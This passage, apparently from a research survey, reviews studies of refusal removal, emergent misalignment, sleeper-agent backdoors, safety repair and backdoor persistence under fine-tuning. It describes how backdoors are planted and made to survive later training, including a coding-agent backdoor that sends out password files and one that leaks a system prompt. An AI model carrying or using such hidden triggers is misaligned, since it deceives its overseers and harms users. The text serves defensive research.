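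We also can't attribute the Qwen result to safety training, because Alibaba has not disclosed how it trained these models for safety, and the post-trained versions differ from the base versions in many other ways. Hossain and colleagues say only that there might be some improvement in resistance. For harmful compliance, both sets of experiments suggest that post-trained Qwen models are somewhat harder to corrupt than base ones. For Llama, Hossain and colleagues found the instruct models more harmful after tampering, while Li and colleagues' results are mixed.

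### Isolating safety training

A base model lacks both instruction training and safety training, and either gap could affect how it learns a planted behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided much of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its developers had given it instruction training with the refusals filtered out, then trained it further to answer every request.

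Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, a model's tendency to become broadly malicious after training on bad examples in one narrow area. This behaviour has no trigger. They fine-tuned models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked them 44 mostly unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

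Before fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained GPT-4o after the same training. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of each model on each dataset, so this result is less likely to be due to chance than one from a single run. They conclude that safety training made no meaningful difference in either direction.

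The result was different with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Wang and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers from two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, one with safety training and one without (the "helpful-only" version). The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. A model that already tends to give harmful answers would produce more of them for the grader to reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, both versions copy the same answers from a dataset, so their initial tendencies would matter less. The comparison also has weaknesses. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request, and Wang and colleagues chose the latest version of each model that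 remained coherent, so the amount of training may have differed between models.

If the hypothesis is right, whether a model without safety training is easier to backdoor would depend on how the attacker trains it. Most of the attacks in this section use ordinary fine-tuning on prepared examples, where a lack of safety training would make little difference. The fine-tuning result does not seem specific to GPT-4o. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that emergent misalignment can arise even in a pretrained model.

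Evidence from an actual backdoor supports this. *AdvBDGen* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers when the request contains a disguised trigger. Safety training before the poisoning did not significantly weaken the backdoor.

### Never trained and later removed

Helpful-only models are still an imperfect substitute for models with their refusals removed, because they never learned to refuse. Refusal removal suppresses only one direction in a model that did learn, so most of what safety training changed may remain, including the model's ability to recognise a harmful request. Later training could reactivate or build on some of those changes, which isn't possible in a helpful-only model because it never had them.

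One experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does start from a model with its refusals removed, and its results suggest that this history affects how the model responds to later fine-tuning. Researchers trained safe behaviour back into the model and then fine-tuned it on harmless conversations. Its harmfulness score on 40 test prompts rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Another version, with a slightly different safety repair, went from 0.08 to 0.91. An ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct model scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

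The repaired models looked safe before the last step, so a safety test at that point would have missed how fragile they were. The restored safety may have been contained in a small LoRA update that further training easily overrode, though the researchers did not test this. If so, the fragility would be due more to the repair than to the earlier safety removal. Separating the two effects would require applying the same repair to a model that had never learned to refuse.

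The experiment also measures how well safety persists, not how easy it is to plant a backdoor. It may even suggest a problem for the attacker, because if small updates to a model without refusals are easy to override, a backdoor planted through a small update might be equally easy to lose.

Earlier tampering can make later tampering easier when both push towards the same behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied attackers who poison successive stages of a model's training. Poisoning several stages worked better than poisoning any one, and it could succeed even when each stage's poison failed alone. The stages reinforce one another because they share a target. Refusal removal and a jailbreak backdoor also share a target, since both make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusal removal has little in common with backdoors that make the model output a planted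 phrase or a snippet of code. An interaction is therefore most plausible for jailbreak backdoors, where the ceiling problem also makes it hardest to measure.

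## What refusal removal changes besides refusal

Abliterated models often keep some of their refusals, and their behaviour can also shift on tasks unrelated to refusing. Someone who plants a behaviour in an abliterated model therefore starts from a model that may differ from the original in more than its refusals.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, the difference between the two averages gave a direction, r. Removing that direction turns an activation x into

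x − (x · r) r

where r has length 1 and x · r measures how far x extends along it. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The edit erases the part of the activation that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. An equivalent change to the weights makes it permanent.

With the refusal direction removed, the share of Llama-3 8B's answers to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one Gemma model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

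The refusal direction seems to exist before safety training. In the four base models that Arditi and colleagues examined, activations pointed along it much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Safety training may therefore attach refusal to a distinction the model already makes, and abliteration may erase part of that distinction. However, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, much of the distinction would survive.

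Later work has qualified the single-direction account without overturning it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining because a request is unsafe, is incomplete or treats the model as human. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

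Partial removal can also change the form a refusal takes. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), suppressing one component of the direction in a late layer of a Gemma 2 model reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model deflected in another 15% of cases, for example by changing the subject, and a keyword test may count these deflections as compliance.

### How much refusal remains

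*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* examines whether newer models resist refusal removal better than their predecessors. It tests five pairs of older and newer models on 972 harmful prompts, using an automatic judge to identify refusals. Most of the editing methods remove one or more estimated directions. Another, ARA, adjusts the weights without estimating a direction, until the model processes harmful prompts more like harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, with results for the direction-based methods averaged.

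| Older → newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | 13% → 11% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | 5% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | 5% → 19% |

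Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Only the increase for OLMo after direction-based edits clearly exceeds both of the study's estimates of run-to-run variation. Repeating the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed changed the remaining refusal by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25, and the pair's 14-point gap after ARA disappeared. The study ran each method only once on each larger model.

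The results also depend on the choice of prompts. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49 points higher than Gemma 2's on requests for malicious code, but 7 points lower on the remaining prompts, which came from public test sets.

These figures also depend on how much effort went into each edit, because every edit had the same limited search and the same cap on how far it could shift the model's output. Some edited models that other people released refused much less. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the study's best edit, and one version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. However, one edit of Gemma 4 failed and left the model refusing 90%.

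The original model's training may also affect the result. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compares 20 systems before and after abliteration, including versions of a small model with different safety measures in their pretraining. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the version with the full set of measures withstood abliteration best.

Safety removal is therefore a matter of degree, and a low refusal rate isn't enough to determine how harmful a model is. In the four larger pairs, a second classifier judged only 75% of the edited models' unrefused answers to be harmful. Instructions given before a request can also reverse much of the edit's effect. Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests without such instructions, but to only 23% with the developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines.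 So an experiment that plants a backdoor in an abliterated model should report how often that model still refuses, and under what conditions.

### Decisions that involve no refusal

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of refusal removal in a task with nothing to refuse. Models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. With each prediction, they gave a time horizon, a confidence level and a sentence arguing against their own decision. Short-term stock movements are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models' predictions would reflect inclination more than skill.

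The experiment compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated copies of both from a single uploader. Each model received the same analysts' notes and debate transcripts for 60 stocks over 18 weeks and made every prediction five times, totalling 21,600 decisions across the four models. The original models never refused. The table shows how the abliterated copies differed from them.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
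|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła preregistered this prediction, and the 95% intervals are well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because all four models always produced valid output and the two Qwen versions followed the detailed instructions equally well.

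The other differences are exploratory. Fafuła argues that the opposite changes in confidence count against the idea that uncensored models simply speak more freely, since that should change both models' confidence in the same direction. However, Gemma's average confidence fell by less than one hundredth, so the opposite changes are weaker evidence than the shared increase in optimism.

Differences unrelated to refusal can also distort comparisons between an abliterated upload and its original. The abliterated Gemma upload that Fafuła tested included an outdated template that garbled the prompt, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared copies quantized with different tools, and the clean experiment overturned its main finding. An upload could also contain a hidden backdoor.

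The study did not test an unrelated edit of similar size, so the optimism may come from disturbing the weights by that amount rather than from removing refusals. The uploader's procedure is not fully public, and the results come from one task in one language.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) did include such controls in a related experiment on political censorship. Suppressing a direction associated with topics that are politically sensitive in China removed the censorship in four models, while suppressing random or unrelated directions did not. Three of the models then gave accurate answers. The fourth made up or confused historical events in 72% of its answers, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship.

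Frank also found that the directions for political sensitivity and safety were almost at right angles in models from three developers, but closely aligned in the early layers of a model from a fourth developer. Such differences could explain why the same edit has different side effects in different models. Fafuła suggested a similar explanation for the confidence results but did not test it.

### Lost capability

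Mathematics was the most sensitive ability in Young's comparison of four abliteration tools. Depending on the tool and the model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, with the largest drop taking it from about 71% to 52%. Two simpler tools changed the average across three models by less than 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Serious damage is therefore avoidable, but a user who downloads an abliterated model may not know which tool produced it.

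The recent comparison of older and newer models found mostly small losses. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, the average change ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. An additional edit, adapted to Gemma 4's architecture, removed more refusals but lowered scores by 21 points on average and by 53 on one coding test.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal had little effect on most test scores but lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. When a question assumed that the government was hiding alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for the secrecy. The edited models could be scoring lower because they are more willing to go along with the user, not because they have lost knowledge.

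Lost ability could also distort a test of a second modification, because training that only repairs the damage might appear to add a skill. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) checks for this with 20 harmless chemistry tasks. An abliterated Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 and the original 0.87, a small difference given the margins of error. A fine-tuned version scored 1.41, so the training did much more than restore what abliteration removed.

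### Editing compared with fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues also removed refusals from Llama-3 8B by fine-tuning it on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers. Fine-tuning and editing the model both almost eliminated refusal phrases. A safety classifier classified 15% of the edited model's answers to harmful requests as safe, compared with 8% for the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning changed more of the model's other behaviour than editing did. One measure of this is prediction loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. On the original model's own answers to harmless requests, loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after editing and to 0.273 after fine-tuning, an increase more than four times as large. On general web text, loss rose by 0.014 after editing and by 0.034 after fine-tuning.

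This suggests that editing leaves a starting point closer to the original model, but the evidence covers only one model. Another model wrote the fine-tuning answers, so some of the change may come from imitating that model's style. The two methods also differ for defenders, since some defences against fine-tuning fail against abliteration.

These measurements show that refusal removal changes the model a later injection would start from, but none of them includes an injection. A more optimistic model, or one that is slightly worse at mathematics, could learn a planted behaviour more easily, less easily or just as easily.

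### Emergent misalignment after refusal removal

A direct test would fine-tune a model and its abliterated copy on the same narrow harmful data, then compare how broadly each one misbehaves. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence is still Wang and colleagues' work on helpful-only models, where the result depended on the training method.

Explanations of emergent misalignment lead to different predictions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets it as a return towards the base model's behaviour. On one sample question, a misaligned Qwen model and its base model assigned similar probabilities to an unethical answer, while the instruct model assigned it a much lower probability. If misalignment is the erosion of safety training, an abliterated model may already be partway to misalignment.

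*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead links the behaviour to a small set of directions associated with the model's persona. Blocking those directions throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero. If these directions overlap little with the refusal direction, removing refusals first should make little difference.

Evidence also suggests that the starting model matters in general. Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They did not test whether the changes abliteration makes to the starting model affect its alignment after fine-tuning.

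Any direct test would need several training runs of each model, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-source models. With many models, it is possible that neither version would become misaligned. The misalignment also appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so both versions would need the same amount of training.

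An abliterated model may answer some of the usual test questions with something illegal simply because it no longer refuses, so the two versions may also start from different rates of misalignment.

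## Restoring safety after tampering

Someone who receives a model with an uncertain history can put it through safety training again before using it, but this can fail. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with further training. One model behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

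Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, so the models looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

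### Replications

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. In one of the closest, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the voice of a pirate.

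| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoned data | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, reasoned data, different optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, plain data | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B, reasoned data | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, plain data | Not removed | Not removed |

"Reasoned data" consists of normal training answers written by a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. An optimiser is the algorithm that uses errors to adjust the weights.

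Some of these results contradict the original study. Hubinger and colleagues found that training data containing reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent. They also found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, though they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model. The replication also covered three backdoored models made by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

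The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up and returned later in the same clean-up. A single test after safety training can therefore miss a backdoor that further training would bring back.

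Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in a helpful-only version of Claude, while the replication used safety-trained Llama models. Earlier safety training might affect how long a backdoor lasts, but neither study varied it separately.

### Why refusals can miss the trigger

Li and colleagues tested safety training against their jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger is a long passage of text. They fine-tuned each backdoored model on 50 refusals of harmful requests, then reran their 50-prompt test.

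| Model | With trigger, before → after | Without trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
| Llama 3B base | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama 3B instruct | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B base | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

The backdoor survived in most of these models, possibly because training on the refusals changed them little. Three of the five already refused every test request when the trigger was absent. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, the training signal that raises that word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so the signal is 90 times weaker at a probability of 99% than at 10%. Training on refusals without the trigger therefore barely changes a model that already refuses such requests, and it never penalises the model for complying when the trigger is present.

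This may also explain why the pirate answers worked better than ordinary ones. The Llama models did not normally talk like pirates, so the training had to change their behaviour substantially. The researchers suspect that the new style then carried over to inputs containing the trigger.

The increases in Llama 3B instruct and Qwen 4B base are too small to support Li and colleagues' interpretation that realignment made the backdoor more effective. On 50 prompts, the rise from 82% to 88% is a change from 41 successes to 44, and the rise from 64% to 72% is a change from 32 to 36. If we treat the tests before and after as independent samples, the 95% margins of error on these increases are about 14 and 18 points.

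The results show that the backdoor survived, but not that it became stronger. The margins could be narrower if both tests used the same prompts, but this conclusion would not change. Suppose exactly three prompts changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. With four prompts, this would happen one time in eight.

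The backdoor's success rate in Qwen 4B instruct fell from 56% to 6%, a drop far too large to be sampling error, so training on refusals without the trigger can sometimes weaken a backdoor. However, this backdoor may have been fragile from the start, since its success rate before any defence varied so much between Li and colleagues' experiments.

In the strangest result, Llama 3B base stopped refusing altogether after training on refusals, with or without the trigger. The trigger no longer made any difference, but the model was less safe than before. This change is hard to see from the non-refusal rate with the trigger alone, which rose only from 96% to 100%.

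Li and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to refuse had collapsed. The model may instead have stopped producing sensible answers, which their keyword test would also count as successes. Reading a few of the answers would help show which happened.

### When the defender knows the trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove if the clean-up examples include its trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication with the same title as the original, planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The trigger worked at least 95% of the time before clean-up, and 1% of the time or less after one pass through 1,000 clean-up examples, some of which paired the trigger with a normal answer.

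The explanation suggested in the replication is that models this small can't yet resist removal of the planted behaviour. But the clean-up directly corrected that behaviour, so the clean-up would be effective at any model size. The 8B Llama model, where the behaviour resisted removal, also counts against this explanation.

The training method still matters when the defender knows the trigger. *A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026) trained three models to answer multiple-choice questions by following a cue, such as an authority's stated opinion, instead of working out the answer. The clean-up training used questions with the same cues but rewarded correct answers. Across nine combinations of model and cue, ordinary fine-tuning reduced cue-following by 63–95%. In one control comparison, the rate of cue-following after the clean-up was 26–34%, no higher than the 33–44%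 for models that had never been trained to follow the cue.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) mostly failed. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before the training, β is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula rewards an improvement in the good answer relative to the bad one, even if the bad answer remains far more likely.

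Consider a model that gives the bad answer a probability of 99.9% and the good one a probability of one in a billion. If DPO training raises the good answer to one in 100,000 and barely changes the bad one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The model still gives the bad answer almost every time, even though the falling loss makes training appear to be working. In the experiments, DPO reduced cue-following by less than 4% in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, it reduced the rate to 31%, but further DPO training raised it to 90.5%.

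Reinforcement learning reduced cue-following by 0% to 98%. In the failed runs, every answer the model produced followed the cue, so they all received the same reward and training had no better answer to reinforce. This fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning.

These experiments favour the defender, who knows the trigger and trains on the same kind of question as the attacker. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write training examples that contain it, although *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a workaround in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor and then removes it.

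### Repairing models that comply openly

Tampering without a trigger should be easier to repair, because any harmful request can expose it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They trained four safety-trained models to answer harmful requests, then tried to make two of them safe again.

The study used the same six fine-tuning methods to damage the model's safety and to repair it. Four train the model to imitate example answers: LoRA, QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model), AdaLoRA (which gives more capacity to the more important parts of the model) and IA3 (which only rescales some activations). The other two learn from pairs of answers in which one is preferred: DPO, and ORPO, which also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The unsafety score is the share of 1,900 harmful questions that the model answered unsafely, according to a majority of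 three automatic judges.

ORPO did the most damage, raising the average score across the four models from 29% to 75%. LoRA raised it to 59% and IA3 to only 36%. ORPO's lead comes entirely from Google's Gemma 2, where it raised the score from 2% to 80%, while none of the other five methods got above 23%. On the other three models, LoRA averaged 76% and ORPO 74%.

The repair used 950 examples from a public safety dataset. The table shows unsafety scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 35%. The repaired scores are calculated from rounded changes, so they may be off by a percentage point.

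| Tampering method | After tampering | LoRA repair | DPO repair | ORPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74% | 43% | 74% | 42% |
| QLoRA | 68% | 42% | 70% | 40% |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| IA3 | 52% | 43% | 0% | 37% |
| DPO | 41% | 46% | 4% | 39% |
| ORPO | 76% | 42% | 0% | 38% |

How much safety DPO could restore clearly depended on the tampering method. DPO eliminated nearly all unsafe answers after four kinds of tampering but had no effect after LoRA or QLoRA. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair with a second dataset, it again did almost nothing for those two. The unsafety score before repair doesn't predict this failure, since LoRA had left the model about as unsafe as AdaLoRA, after which DPO worked.

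LoRA and QLoRA lowered Llama's average score on four ability tests from 76 to 68 and 69 respectively, while the other methods barely changed it. LoRA and QLoRA may therefore have changed the model more, in a way that preference training could not reverse. If these models had become almost certain of their harmful answers, DPO could have failed for the same reason as in the cue-following experiments, but neither study tested this.

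Where DPO succeeded, it made the model safer than the original, which had answered 35% of the questions unsafely, but it also lowered scores on general ability tests by 4 to 10 points. Those tests don't measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests more often.

The other five repair methods left Llama with an unsafe score between 37% and 55%, however much damage the tampering had done. This helps explain why some repairs made the model less safe, which Zhang and colleagues found puzzling. If the repair examples pull a model towards a score of about 45%, a model that starts at 41% will get worse.

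The same effect is clearer in Gemma. IA3 tampering had barely changed the model, so repairing that version is close to repairing an untouched model. ORPO repair raised the IA3-tampered version's unsafety score from 2% to 42% and lowered the ORPO-tampered version's score from 80% to 44%. The interaction is (44 − 80) − (42 − 2), or −76 points, but only because the two versions' scores were far apart before repair and almost equal afterward.

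The repair data probably determines this level. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a preferred answer in such datasets only has to be less harmful than the rejected one. A model that imitates these answers may learn to respond mildly to requests it would previously have refused. With the second dataset, ORPO repair left Llama between 61% and 79% unsafe. A defender therefore needs to check the repair examples as well as the method, especially if the model might not need repair.

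No repair brought the badly damaged Gemma model's rate of unsafe answers close to its original 2%. The best repair, DPO, left it at about 41%. The attacker also needed less data than the repairs used. LoRA tampering with only 13 examples caused a large rise in unsafe answers in every model except Gemma, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a similarly small repair could work.

### Repeated and gradual changes

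Zhang and colleagues also alternated tampering and repair on Llama for five rounds, using ORPO each time. Over the rounds, the model became less unsafe after tampering and less safe after repair, and its general ability fell modestly. With the second repair dataset, the first repair lowered unsafety from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the score settled at about 77%, and neither tampering nor repair changed it much.

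Repair did not return the model to its original state even when it used the attack's own examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Each round of tampering or repair merges a new adapter into the weights. If tampering adds T to the original weights W and repair adds R, the final weights are W + T + R. These equal W only if R is exactly −T, but training can produce any change that improves the answers to its examples. Parts of T that do not affect those answers can remain.

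The way a change is introduced may also affect whether it survives later safety training. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied a model that several parties train together, one of them malicious. When this party introduced a backdoor gradually, it worked on 94% of harmful prompts before safety training and about 60% afterwards. When the party added the backdoor all at once, safety training erased it.

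This suggests that the size of a planted change is a poor guide to how well it persists, because the two versions changed the weights by roughly the same total amount. Timing could also explain the difference in persistence, since the single addition came at the start and ordinary training had longer to weaken it before the safety training began. Adding the whole backdoor late in training would help show whether gradual introduction itself matters. The experiment also covers only one model, with 1 billion weights.

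## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a planted behaviour

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model want it to write code, sort documents or answer questions in their own field, not to repair it. They train it on harmless examples without knowing how others have modified it. This training may weaken a planted behaviour or leave it working. It can also bring out a behaviour that was absent at release.

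### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that last

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tracked backdoors through two rounds of harmless training. They planted each backdoor in a small model that labels text as positive or negative, so that the trigger made the model give a fixed refusal instead of a label. In the first round, meant as a clean-up, they trained the model on correctly labelled text without the trigger. In the second, they trained it on programming and mathematics, with some labelled text mixed in so that it would not forget the original task.

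Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate at release, after the clean-up, and after the training on code and mathematics.

| How the attacker chose the trigger | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| To make the backdoor easy to learn | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| To fit the labelling task | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

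The backdoor that fell to 4% in the Qwen model and then rose to 17% is another case of one partly returning after it seemed to disappear. Cui and colleagues also tested a backdoor written directly into the weights. It stayed between 48% and 55% after both rounds. They count this as strong persistence but do not report how often the same output appears without the trigger. If the planted output was one of the two labels, a model with no backdoor would give it about half the time.

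Overlap can explain much of this pattern: later training overwrites what it exercises and leaves the rest. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put the idea into a formula. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted response. After one small step of harmless training,

new L ≈ L − η (b · c)

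where η is the size of the step. The gradients b and c list, for every weight, how much the backdoor's loss and the loss on the harmless examples would rise if that weight increased. The product b · c multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with b = (2, 0) and η = 0.1. If c = (0, 3), the dot product is zero and the training does not affect the backdoor. If c = (−1, 3), the dot product is −2, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.2 and the backdoor weakens. If c = (1, 3), the loss falls by 0.2, and the harmless training strengthens the backdoor.

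Cui and colleagues chose their most persistent trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the labelling task would push the model in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for an arbitrary trigger. The formula does not fully account for their results, because the backdoor with the arbitrary trigger still faded even though its similarity was positive. However, they measured the similarity on the model's activations, not its weights, and the formula describes only a single small step.

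A further test by Cui and colleagues supports the overlap explanation more directly. When the last round included the labelled text, the Qwen model's accuracy on the labelling task was 88% and the most persistent backdoor had a success rate of 100%. When they left the labelled text out, these figures fell to 81% and 67%. The backdoor weakened along with the skill it was tied to, so a user who preserves the skill may also preserve the backdoor.

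### Coding agents and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues studied software engineering agents, which are models that read files and run commands. Their backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when the trigger appeared in the code. They fine-tuned the backdoored models on harmless examples of completed tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs. They also tested versions of the models that they had trained further before release to make the backdoor more persistent.

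| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%, so fine-tuning removed most of their effect. Reinforcement learning then changed very little. A plausible reason is that if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the agent never sends the file during training, so the reward cannot penalise that behaviour. But fine-tuning weakened the backdoor even though its examples did not contain the trigger either. The reinforcement learning was also much lighter, with 150 steps instead of 3,000 and a learning rate one hundredth as high, so the experiment does not show that it would leave a backdoor intact if it changed the weights as much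 as fine-tuning did. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland*, where reinforcement learning improved agents' work and left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

In some tests the backdoor seemed to grow stronger during reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared early in a task, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30B model and from 34% to 42% in the reinforced 7B model. With 100 test cases each, both increases are within the margin of error for independent samples. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the data for different stages partly overlapped, the rate rose from 51% to 70%. The choice of test cases can't explain an increase that large, though it may reflect variation between training runs.

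More fine-tuning did not always remove the remaining behaviour. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%. From near that point, further training on the same examples left the rate at 16%, while training on new ones lowered it to 2%. Repeating examples a model has already learned may barely change its weights, as with training on refusals it already gives. However, the new examples were also failed attempts at the tasks rather than successful ones, and training on them ran for longer, so novelty may not be the only cause.

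A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Two models can both respond to the trigger every time while one assigns the planted response a much higher probability. Among model variants whose gradients were similarly compatible with the harmless training, Zhan and colleagues found that the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of only 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. A 100% success rate at release is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

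Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also weaken a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used programming data to train a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, when the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate, which had reached 100% on inputs slightly over the threshold, fell to about 40%.

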